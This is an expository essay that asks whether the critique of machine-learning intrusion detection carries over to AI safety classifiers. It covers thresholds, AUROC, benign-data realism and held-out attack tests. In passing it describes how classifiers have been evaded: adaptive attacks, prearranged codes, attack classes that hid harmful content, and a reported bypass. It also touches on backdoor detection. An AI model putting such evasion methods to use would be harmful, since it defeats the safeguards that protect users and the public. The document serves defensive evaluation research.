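# Does the Critique of Machine-Learning Intrusion Detection Apply to Robustness Claims for AI Safety Classifiers?

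## The two kinds of detector and how each is tested

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when it detects a suspected attack. A safety classifier is a learned model that judges whether a language model's input or output text is harmful, so that the developer can block or review it. Both must find a few attacks in a large stream of mostly legitimate activity. Network security researchers spent about two decades finding out why intrusion detectors built with machine learning performed poorly in operation despite good scores in papers. AI developers now publish similar-looking scores for their safety classifiers, and it is an open question how far the critique from network security applies to them.

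The answer matters because developers rely on these classifiers when deciding whether to release a model. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone and differed only in its extra safeguards, chiefly a new set of classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described these safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Anthropic did the same with the next version in September, according to its *System Card* (2026). OpenAI reasoned similarly about its model Astra, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. It concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards, including classifiers, "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe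 harm" for release.

Doubts about safeguards can also delay a model's release. Eadicicco (2026) reported at the end of November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place, "and how they test them".

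### What each detector does

The guide that NIST (2007), the US standards institute, summarised divides intrusion detection products into four classes: network-based, wireless, network behaviour analysis and host-based. A network-based system (NIDS) typically judges a single connection. For example, an office computer might contact an outside server, exchange 200 kilobytes and close the connection after four seconds. A misuse detection system compares this connection with precise descriptions of known attacks, finds no match and lets it pass. An anomaly detection system compares it with a learned profile of normal activity. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, which set out the best-known critique of machine learning for intrusion detection, pictured anomaly detection as a plot of sessions by volume and duration. The four-second connection would sit among thousands like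 it, while one that sent 30 gigabytes outward over six hours would sit far from the rest. The detector would flag the larger transfer whether it was a theft or a backup.

A safety classifier labels a piece of conversation as benign or harmful. A question about raised values in a blood test is benign, though Fable 5's classifiers would probably have stopped it at launch, because Anthropic had set them to block almost all biology queries. A request for help purifying a restricted chemical is harmful. A NIDS typically alerts an analyst, who decides what to do, whereas when a classifier fires on Fable 5, the system automatically passes the request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user.

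Developers place classifiers at several points. An input classifier scores the user's request. An output classifier scores the answer of the guarded model, meaning the language model whose traffic the classifier screens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic whose output classifier produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can cut an answer off midway. Either kind of classifier can miss attacks when used alone. For example, an answer in a prearranged code looks harmless without the request that set up the code, so Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block such requests. Other classifiers score the request and the answer together. Probes are small classifiers that work on the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. OpenAI added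 activation classifiers to its safeguards with GPT-5.6, the model before Astra.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The cut-off for "universal" varies. Sharma and colleagues require the strategy to work on "the vast majority of queries", while Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 describes a user interacting with the model as if the safeguards were absent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in data that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. The user is therefore usually the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

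### The shared test procedure

Researchers test both kinds of detector in much the same way. They collect benign items and attacks, set some aside, train the detector on the rest, and measure how well it separates attacks from benign items in the part they set aside. Every step involves choices, and *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) documents its own in enough detail to serve as a worked example. The paper tests, on four chat models, four jailbreak detectors that use the guarded model's internals.

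Their benign items came from Dolly, a set of curated instructions, and from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real users. Their attacks covered twelve families of jailbreak, all from the public release of one of the tested detectors. In intrusion detection, the benign items are recorded connections, and researchers often launch or replay the attacks themselves.

The data is then split into training and test sets. If the same item appears in both, a detector can score well by memorizing it, so Tehabsim and colleagues removed duplicates and overlaps. They trained one of their detectors, a simple probe, on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. A pure anomaly detector would train on benign items alone, and attacks would appear only in the test set.

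Prompts are mostly labeled by source, so a prompt from an attack collection counts as an attack and one from Dolly counts as benign. The same researchers checked the labels from two standard benchmarks by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track usable harm. They therefore interpret their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, which may differ from the share of harmful answers prevented.

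The trained detector gives every item a score, and someone has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the deployed detector acts. A common method starts from a calibration set $C$ of benign items and a tolerable rate of false alarms $\alpha$:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of item $x$, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores fall below. In one setting, Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on 200 Dolly prompts. With $\alpha$ at 5%, about ten of those prompts score above the threshold. With $\alpha$ at 1%, about two do, so the two or three highest-scoring prompts determine the threshold. The formula sets the threshold from benign data alone, and the share of attacks the detector catches depends on where that threshold falls.

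### Reading the scores

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that it flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags. Suppose a detector gives ten benign items the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.70, and gives five attacks 0.25, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Three possible thresholds give these results:

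| Threshold | Attacks flagged | TPR | Benign items flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.22 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold, so each row of the table is one point on it. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, so it can easily be worked out by counting pairs. Five attacks and ten benign items make 50 pairs. The attack at 0.25 outscores six benign items, the attack at 0.60 outscores nine, and the other three outscore all ten. The attack therefore scores higher in 45 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90.

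The number does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but less useful to anyone who has to run one. If the attack scores changed so that four attacks outscored every benign item and the fifth outscored only five, the count would again be 45 out of 50, but this detector would catch 80% of attacks with no false alarms, where the earlier one caught 60%. The gap can be much wider in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues found attack families for which a detector had a high AUROC and a low TPR at its threshold.

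The choice of threshold alone can greatly change a result. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a test of a fast prompt filter on 60 prompts from an attack family outside the filter's training data. The filter caught none of them at its default threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03. Whether the lower setting is usable depends on how many benign prompts score between 0.03 and 0.25, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

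Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately lets its classifiers fire on some requests that are likely benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and it corresponds to choosing a lower row in the table. Retraining, by contrast, produces a new detector with a new curve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules that define restricted content, retrained the classifier, and cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. That figure measures the change in how often the classifier fires. The paper gives no TPR for the new classifier, though it offers some reassurance that the company verified it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

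### Three claims that go by the name of robustness

Developers and researchers call a detector robust when they mean rather different things, and the evidence for one meaning may say nothing about another.

The most modest claim is that the detector catches attacks like those in its training data. Randomly splitting a single dataset into training and test sets tests only this claim. Anthropic made such a claim soon after launching Fable 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way past the safeguards, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for all users from June 12 until July 1. Anthropic said the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that the classifier stops that technique, but it provides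 very little evidence about how well it would stop a new one.

A more demanding claim is that the detector catches attacks from new sources. To test it, researchers keep a whole source out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) leaves out one attack family at a time and reports an average TPR of 99.98% on the missing family, with no false positives. However, the benign prompts came from one pool that the researchers split 70/20/10 into training, validation and test sets, so only the attacks came from a new source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) instead leaves out an entire dataset at a time, so none of the test data comes from a collection used in training. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests a guardrail in commercial use, mainly on production traffic from real users rather than benchmarks, with a few benign cases added where that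 traffic supplied too few.

Even a new source is usually a static attack set, a fixed collection of attacks written without reference to the detector under test. The hardest claim to support is that the detector withstands an adaptive attacker, who sees what it blocks, revises the attack and tries again. A static set cannot show this because its attacks do not change in response to the detector. The usual evidence is red-teaming, in which people try to break the system on the developer's behalf. Red-teamers spent over 3,000 hours trying to break the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues.

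Published safety claims often don't separate robustness to known attacks from robustness to adaptive attackers. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 cites an outside partner who found that the model complied with no harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without any of 30 jailbreak techniques. Those techniques were already public, so the result is evidence about known attacks. The same post cites a bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, which is evidence about adaptive attackers, and adds that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a broader claim for Astra, calling it "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor based on offline tests, regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and new rounds of red-teaming. The regression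 tests concern known attacks and the red-teaming concerns new attempts to break the system, but "robust" covers both, as well as both the model's own refusals and any classifier around it.

The following sections go through the test procedure, from the choice of benign items to the meaning of a failed attack, and explain which of these claims each part can support.

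## What Sommer and Paxson argued, and what it depends on

Anomaly detection had a long history when Sommer and Paxson criticised it. Dorothy Denning introduced its basic assumption, that attacks differ measurably from normal activity, in 1987. An early system, IDES, profiled each user by details such as login frequency, password failures and session length. A 2009 survey listed eleven families of techniques that researchers had tried on network intrusion. Yet Sommer and Paxson found "hardly any machine learning NIDS in real-world deployments". Operators instead ran Snort, a misuse detection program.

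Meanwhile, machine learning was doing well at reading printed characters, translating text, recommending products and filtering spam. Sommer and Paxson asked what makes finding attacks different, and identified six challenges. They recommended ways to use machine learning better rather than rejecting it, and a later section compares those recommendations with the remedies that AI developers chose.

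### The six challenges

Machine learning is mostly good at finding things that resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to find activity unlike anything in its training data. This problem, called outlier detection, makes several of the other challenges worse.

Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendation, where a customer can ignore a bad suggestion. An analyst may spend an hour investigating a false alarm from a NIDS, and if the NIDS misses an attack, the organisation may lose its data. Because attacks are rare, even a low FPR can produce far more false alarms than real ones, as Axelsson had argued ten years earlier.

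Even a correct alert may not help the analyst much. An anomaly detector reports that a connection is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Part of the gap exists because local policies differ. Some forbid file-sharing traffic that others allow, so a detector cannot learn from traffic alone which anomalies matter.

Normal traffic is itself very irregular. In their conference talk the two researchers showed measurements by Leland and colleagues, who had counted packets on a local network in August 1989. The counts look about equally bursty whether each point on the plot covers a hundredth of a second or 100 seconds. One would expect longer intervals to smooth the bursts out. If the counts were independent, the variance of an average over $m$ intervals would fall as $1/m$. In traffic of this kind, which statisticians call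 self-similar, it falls more slowly:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(X^{(m)}\right) \propto m^{-\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

When $\beta$ is 0.4, for example, averaging over 10,000 intervals cuts the variance by a factor of about 40 instead of 10,000. A profile of normal volume therefore stays imprecise even with large amounts of data, and an ordinary burst can look like an attack.

Researchers also struggled to test their detectors properly. Real traffic contains private communications, so operators rarely release it. Many researchers instead used recordings that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had made in 1998 and 1999 on a simulated Air Force network, or the KDD Cup dataset derived from them. Sommer and Paxson objected that the traffic was synthetic and that the attacks no longer resembled current ones.

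The last challenge is the adversarial setting. An attacker may well change an attack to get it past a NIDS, whereas people rarely disguise letters to fool a character reader.

Safety researchers, including Tehabsim and colleagues, now cite the paper too. Sommer and Paxson stressed that researchers tested detectors on unrepresentative data, and thought the lack of suitable public data was arguably the biggest obstacle to sound evaluation. Old attacks were a smaller part of their argument, mainly a complaint about two particular datasets. They accepted that evasion was a serious problem in theory but expected it to matter less in practice than the other challenges, because most attackers of the time were indiscriminately looking for any vulnerable machine. A common summary of the paper is that detectors looked good only because researchers tested them on unrepresentative data and old attacks,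 and that real attackers then adapted. This is accurate about the unrepresentative data but close to wrong about adaptation.

The stronger warning about adaptive attackers comes from other work. *When Benchmarks Lie* credits it to Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and argued that static tests overstate robustness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that "adversaries typically develop new attacks" to get around defences that used to work. Someone who doubts a safety classifier because attackers will adapt may well be right, but the 2010 paper offers little support for that doubt.

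### Learning only from normal traffic

The "closed world" in the paper's title is the assumption that, when a developer supplies examples of only one class, everything else belongs to the other. For an anomaly detector, the examples are of benign traffic. Sommer and Paxson accepted that the assumption can work if the model is very precise or if mistakes have minor consequences. In intrusion detection, irregular traffic makes a precise model hard to build, and mistakes have serious consequences.

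A little probability shows what the detector loses by learning from one class. An anomaly detector flags an item $x$ when such items are rare in benign traffic, meaning that their frequency falls below some limit $\varepsilon$:

$$p(x \mid \text{benign}) < \varepsilon$$

A detector that has learned from both classes can instead compare how common such items are among attacks and among benign traffic, and flag $x$ when the ratio exceeds some threshold $t$:

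$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{attack})}{p(x \mid \text{benign})} > t$$

Suppose that one benign connection in 10,000 is a huge transfer to the company's backup provider, and another one in 10,000 is a huge transfer to an unfamiliar server. The anomaly detector gives both the same score, so it flags both or neither. Now suppose that 5% of known attacks are huge transfers to an unfamiliar server, and one in 100,000 is a huge transfer to the backup provider. A detector trained on both attacks and benign traffic can divide how often each kind of transfer occurs among attacks by how often it occurs among benign connections. This ratio is 500 for the unfamiliar server and 0.1 for the backup provider, so almost any reasonable threshold separates them. The anomaly detector in effect uses the same ratio but with $p(x \mid \text{attack})$ fixed at one value for every $x$, as if attackers chose their actions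 at random. It therefore needs a very good description of everything normal, whereas a detector trained on both classes only has to learn where the classes differ.

Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, listed the conditions anomaly detection needs to work well. Normal traffic must fill a region with clear boundaries, and where researchers train on benign traffic only, that traffic must contain no attacks. Attacks must be rare and unusual, every anomaly must be malicious, and the detector must find all kinds of attack equally well. Rimmer and colleagues checked these assumptions against the research of the following decade, and none held up in full. Scanning, in which someone probes a network for reachable machines, now makes up a large part of background traffic. One study they cite found that attacks are on average more unusual than benign traffic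 but that the two overlap strongly. Rimmer and colleagues concluded that an anomaly flagged by a network intrusion detection system is most probably a false alert. Commercial products very rarely use anomaly detection alone, and usually combine it with misuse detection.

Three of the six challenges come at least partly from training on benign traffic only. The outlier detection problem comes entirely from this, and the semantic gap largely does, since a detector trained on labelled attacks can at least report which kind of attack an item resembles. The diversity of benign traffic does less damage when the detector has examples of both classes, although it can still mistake unusual benign items for attacks. The cost of errors, the difficulty of evaluation and the risk of evasion remain however one trains the detector.

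### Learning from both classes

Most safety classifiers learn from both harmful and harmless examples. Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a written list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes how to acquire restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and added ordinary harmless text.

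The researchers found that specifying the permitted content was essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. This fits the argument about ratios. Questions about the properties of household chemicals are probably rare among all conversations, and a classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry could easily learn to treat the subject itself as a warning sign.

Sommer and Paxson considered this kind of training promising. They suggested that machine learning is well suited to finding variants of known attacks, where researchers can train on examples of the attacks as well as on normal traffic. Their example of success within security was spam filtering, because developers could train on large collections of both spam and legitimate mail. Their objection to the closed-world assumption therefore doesn't apply to most safety classifiers.

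Learned classifiers also seem to have an advantage over fixed patterns in jailbreak detection, whereas network operators preferred Snort's fixed patterns. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, rule-based defences have trouble with new techniques that match no existing pattern, and trained classifiers generalize better to them.

### Whether new jailbreaks bring the problem back

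A safety classifier may have seen thousands of jailbreaks in training, but a new jailbreak is not among them. Rimmer and colleagues use "closed world" to describe a detector that has learned the known attacks and assumes that no other kind will appear. In 2010 the term meant nearly the reverse, the assumption that everything outside the benign examples is an attack. A safety classifier avoids the 2010 assumption, but it may still depend on future attacks resembling past ones.

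Some results suggest that this dependence isn't very damaging. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on BERT, a small and fairly old language model. They removed one jailbreak strategy at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on the removed strategy. It still caught 92% to 100% of the attacks, compared with 98.3% in a random split. The lowest figure was for ethical appeals, the strategy least like the others. Three of the five strategies belonged to a single family, so when one was removed, its close relatives stayed in the training data. Another model sorted most of the jailbreaks by strategy and was right a little over 80% of the time, so some examples of the removed strategy may also have stayed in the training data under another label.

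Sharma and colleagues ran a harder test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts, using techniques and text transformations they had held out when augmenting their training data. These included some entirely new jailbreaks and some designed specifically to get past classifiers. The system refused over 95% of the attempts with classifiers, against 14% without them. However, all of the attempts pursued ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the training data also covered.

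This may be the main reason for optimism about unseen jailbreaks. The developer decides in advance which subjects are off limits, so an attacker who heavily rewords a request can still need an answer about a subject the classifier has learned. A network anomaly detector has no comparable list of forbidden outcomes to learn from. This advantage lasts only while the subject stays recognisable. About a year after the original system, Cunningham and colleagues reported two classes of attack that evaded it. Both made harmful content hard to recognise for classifiers that judged the request and the answer separately. Anthropic responded with a classifier that judges the answer together with the request.

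*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about change over time. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week on new prompts, using its own classifications as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the one that was never retrained.

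Retraining worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, but the dataset may make the change look slower than it was. Piet and colleagues produced about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by sampling from only 76 distinct ones, according to votes on a website where people shared them. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. When they tested the retrained detector on attacks from two automated methods absent from their data, it caught only 9% from one method and 12% from the other. A separate monitor that judged prompts by their effect on a language model, instead of by their wording, caught 40% and 59%, but it was less accurate than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks.

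These results suggest that a classifier trained on both classes detects new attacks well when they resemble old ones but can fail badly when they don't. The experiment in *When Benchmarks Lie* falls in between: one probe's AUROC dropped from 0.996 to 0.912 when the test prompts came from datasets not used in training, although part of that drop may reflect quirks of the datasets. This roughly matches the 2010 paper, in which Sommer and Paxson recommended machine learning for finding variants of known attacks and doubted its use for finding novel ones. Part of the old problem therefore returns in a milder form, and its size depends on how much real attacks differ from the training data.

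### Spam filters, intrusion detectors and safety classifiers

Even if safety classifiers are trained in the same way as spam filters, the two differ in other ways that affect how well a detector has to work. The success of spam filtering may therefore be a weaker precedent than the similarity in training suggests.

| | Spam filter | NIDS | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | An unwanted message | Possibly stolen data or a long intrusion | Ranges from an offensive answer to help with a weapon |
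| Cost of a false alarm | A lost message, occasionally an important one | An analyst's time | A refusal or a weaker answer for a legitimate user |
| Training data | Plenty of spam and legitimate mail | Plenty of traffic, mostly private, with few labelled attacks | Private conversations, with many synthetic harmful examples |
| Attacker's motive | Reaching many people cheaply | In 2010 mostly opportunistic, with some targeted attacks | Ranges from curiosity to serious harm |

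The most important difference between spam filters and safety classifiers is how much harm a miss can do. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that missing a spam message does little harm, while losing a legitimate one can do a lot. Developers could therefore tune their filters to catch obvious spam and accept that many new variants would get through. Developers of a safety classifier that guards against help with weapons can't accept misses as freely, because the new variants may be the attacks that matter most. In this respect the classifier is closer to a NIDS, so the record of spam filters is weaker evidence about it than one might expect from the similar training.

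A single miss may still be less serious than it sounds. Sharma and colleagues argued that a non-expert needs reliable and detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a long technical process. In their simple model of $N$ steps, the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers were useful, the chance of getting through every step would be $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. The calculation leaves out repeated attempts at the same step. It also assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful for the case that worries developers most, a universal jailbreak, because one that works on one question will probably work on the next. How serious a miss is therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker can reproduce it.

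A false alarm from a NIDS takes up an analyst's time, so the size of the security team limits how many alerts the system can usefully raise. When a safety classifier raises a false alarm, a user's legitimate request is refused, so developers can probably accept more false alarms than a network operator could. There is still a limit. The prototype that red-teamers attacked in the study by Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which the researchers called impractical.

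Developers of safety classifiers have better data in some ways than intrusion detection researchers had. They hold records of real use, and they can generate harmful examples with a language model whenever the policy changes. Spam filter developers had an even better source of data, a steady supply of real attacks. A developer worried about biological weapons presumably has very few real attempts to learn from, and has to assume that the synthetic ones are similar.

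Attackers' motives are harder to compare. To simulate which jailbreaks people would use, Piet and colleagues assumed that novices copy whatever is popular and that experienced users follow whatever is gaining votes. If that is roughly right, most people who attempt jailbreaks are as opportunistic as the network attackers of 2010. But they can reuse the work of the few who are more skilled and determined, so many others may soon be able to exploit a weakness that one person finds.

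### When a criticism carries over

In the rest of the comparison, a criticism of intrusion detection applies to a safety classifier only if the circumstances that produced the problem also hold for that classifier. It isn't enough that both are learned detectors in a security setting, or that both have a high reported AUROC.

The closed-world criticism depends on the detector being trained on benign examples alone. It would apply to a jailbreak detector that learned only from harmless prompts and flagged whatever looked unusual, but it doesn't apply to the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues. A classifier trained on both benign and attack examples may still have the same weakness for some other reason. Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained this way did poorly on unfamiliar automated attacks.

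The answer can also differ between two tests of similar classifiers. Intrusion detection researchers used artificial data largely because they could not get real traffic. Piet and colleagues had much the same problem. They wrote that testing on providers' user traffic would be most accurate but that privacy restrictions ruled it out, so they assembled a substitute from public sources. Sharma and colleagues, working inside Anthropic, could measure refusals on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from the company's service. The complaint about access to real traffic therefore applies to Piet and colleagues' university study but not to Anthropic's measurement of refusals.

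## Whether the benign test data resemble real use

An FPR is measured on a particular sample of benign traffic. If that sample is cleaner than the traffic the detector will handle in use, the measured FPR will be too low. Intrusion detection researchers had this problem with the best-known dataset in their field, and much current work on safety classifiers has it too.

### The simulated Air Force base

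In 1998 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a blind comparison of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The organisers needed attacks to measure detection and ordinary traffic to measure false alarms. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues (2000) explain that they first considered attacking a working network and recording the traffic, but this would have exposed private information and might have damaged systems that people needed. They also considered removing the sensitive parts from recorded traffic and adding attacks afterwards, but someone would have had to examine every email, file transfer and browser session, and the added attacks could have left telltale artifacts. They instead built a private network and generated the traffic themselves.

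Software imitated hundreds of programmers, secretaries, managers and other staff at a small Air Force base, and a few real machines appeared on the network as thousands. Simulated programmers edited and compiled C programs, while simulated secretaries edited documents and sent mail. Some emails were real messages from public mailing lists. In others, words and pairs of words occurred about as often as in a sample of roughly 10,000 real emails. Because the test network had no internet connection, a program collected web pages from thousands of real sites beforehand. People did jobs too complex to automate, such as upgrading software. According to Lippmann and colleagues, the mix of services and its variation over the day resembled those on real bases.

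The best systems caught 63% to 93% of the attacks that also appeared in the training data, at ten false alarms a day. Lincoln Laboratory repeated the exercise in 1999 with more attacks, a Windows machine and some attack-free training data. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports that more than 90 sites had downloaded at least part of the 1998 recordings. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, 2001) calls the background traffic "realistic".

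### McHugh's objection

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that nobody had shown that the simulated benign traffic resembled real traffic. The organisers had compared features such as the wording of emails and how often people used common programs, but two streams of traffic can match on those measures and still set off very different numbers of false alarms. To validate the simulation, the organisers needed to show that detectors raised false alarms on it at about the same rate as on real traffic. McHugh found no published evidence that they had done so or had run a pilot study.

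He also had reason to expect a difference because real networks carry a lot of odd but innocent traffic, which he called "crud". Badly written network software sometimes sets off storms of packets that look exactly like a deliberate flooding attack, and computers resend data that differs from the original. As far as McHugh could tell, the organisers had not considered including any of this, so an anomaly detector would have encountered much less of it on the simulated base than on a real one. McHugh didn't claim that the results were wrong. He answered "Perhaps and perhaps not" on whether the artificial setting mattered, but he thought the experimenter had to show that it didn't.

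The amount of traffic was another problem. McHugh examined four days of the 1998 training data and found average rates between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second. A single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500, and the whole engineering school, with about 1,000 workstations and servers, averaged about 10,000. In their account of the 1999 evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues acknowledged that their traffic, about 411 megabytes a day, was light compared with traffic at some large commercial and academic sites. They said this volume matched what they had measured at one small base and kept the files small enough to send over the internet.

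The 1999 figure works out at 38 kilobits per second. McHugh expected false alarms to rise in proportion to traffic if the mix stayed the same. By a rough calculation on that assumption, a detector that raised ten false alarms a day on the simulated base would raise about 130 in the university building and about 2,600 across the engineering school. Lippmann and colleagues wrote that more than hundreds a day make a system almost unusable. A detector that is practical on a small network could therefore be almost unusable on a large one, even if its FPR per connection stayed the same.

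In practice the mix also changes, because a larger network has more kinds of software and more unusual users. Ten years later, Sommer and Paxson warned against drawing conclusions about large networks from a laboratory's own traffic, which was often all that researchers could record. Privacy concerns, legal barriers, and the risk of revealing business secrets or network weaknesses kept operators from sharing better data.

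### Curated prompts and real users

Many researchers who test safety classifiers measure false alarms on exam questions and coding exercises. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its detector flagged fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts on average across seven standard benchmarks, and none in a set of school mathematics problems or a set of programming tasks. On Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and probably the closest of the seven to everyday requests, it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%, depending on the guarded model. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports even lower false-alarm rates for the answers its probe screened, averaging 0.01% to 0.04% over five datasets. Four of these consist of mathematics, programming or science questions, and the fifth is Dolly, the set of curated instructions that Tehabsim and colleagues used.

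Tehabsim and colleagues tested directly whether a threshold chosen on such data still works on prompts from real users. Their four detectors read the guarded model's internals in different ways:

- MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with a bank of 1,600 known benign and malicious prompts.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how training on it would change the model, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
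- HiddenDetect looks for internal activity associated with refusals.
- A simple linear probe learns to separate benign from malicious prompts by the model's activations.

As a baseline, they added a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

The researchers set the threshold $\tau_\alpha$ from a benign calibration set $C$, with the same quantile formula as before, and then measured how often the scores $s(x)$ in a different benign set $B$ exceeded it:

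$$\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}_B = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\mathbf{1}\left[s(x) > \tau_\alpha\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the detector flags $x$ and 0 when it doesn't. If $B$ and $C$ come from the same source, the result should be close to $\alpha$, apart from sampling noise, but it may not be if they come from different sources.

With $\alpha$ set to 5% and 200 Dolly prompts used for calibration, MTK flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign ones, depending on the model. The researchers estimated that chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, and most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. On WildChat, 19 of 20 combinations exceeded 5%, some only slightly.

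The researchers also checked more mundane explanations. Calibrating MTK on an equally small sample of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than calibrating it on Dolly, so sample size was not the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. The most likely cause is that Dolly prompts score lower than real ones, which puts the threshold too low. This is unsurprising for MTK and the probe, because both use other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, but still imperfectly.

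Other detectors have shown similar problems. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that flags text by its similarity to other text. At its threshold, the guardrail raised no alerts on 192 legitimate calibration cases. On 192 new legitimate cases, with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. No alerts in 192 cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1.6%, but not with one near 36%.

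*SpecGuard* (2026) helps explain how a detector's score can remain informative while a threshold set on one kind of data fails on another. The method tries to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off in a model, by measuring how often the model accepts text drafted by a smaller model. On clean prompts, which contain no trigger, this acceptance rate averaged about 0.83 for mathematics problems and 0.68 for news summaries. Triggered prompts scored lower on average than clean ones in all four domains tested, but a threshold suited to mathematics could easily flag clean summaries.

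But the problem doesn't affect every detector. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set thresholds on its own benchmark and tested them on about 1,000 ordinary chats that users had shared. One detector flagged 11.6% or 20% of the chats, depending on the benchmark version, while two others flagged none. A test on curated data may give about the right FPR, but researchers can't know this without testing on real conversations.

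### How the benign sample changes the detection rate

A bad benign sample can distort the measured share of attacks caught as well as the FPR, as the results for the linear probe of Tehabsim and colleagues show. Each threshold in this table was set for a target FPR of 5%, and the attacks are the same throughout.

| Guarded model | FPR on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from ToxicChat |
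|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
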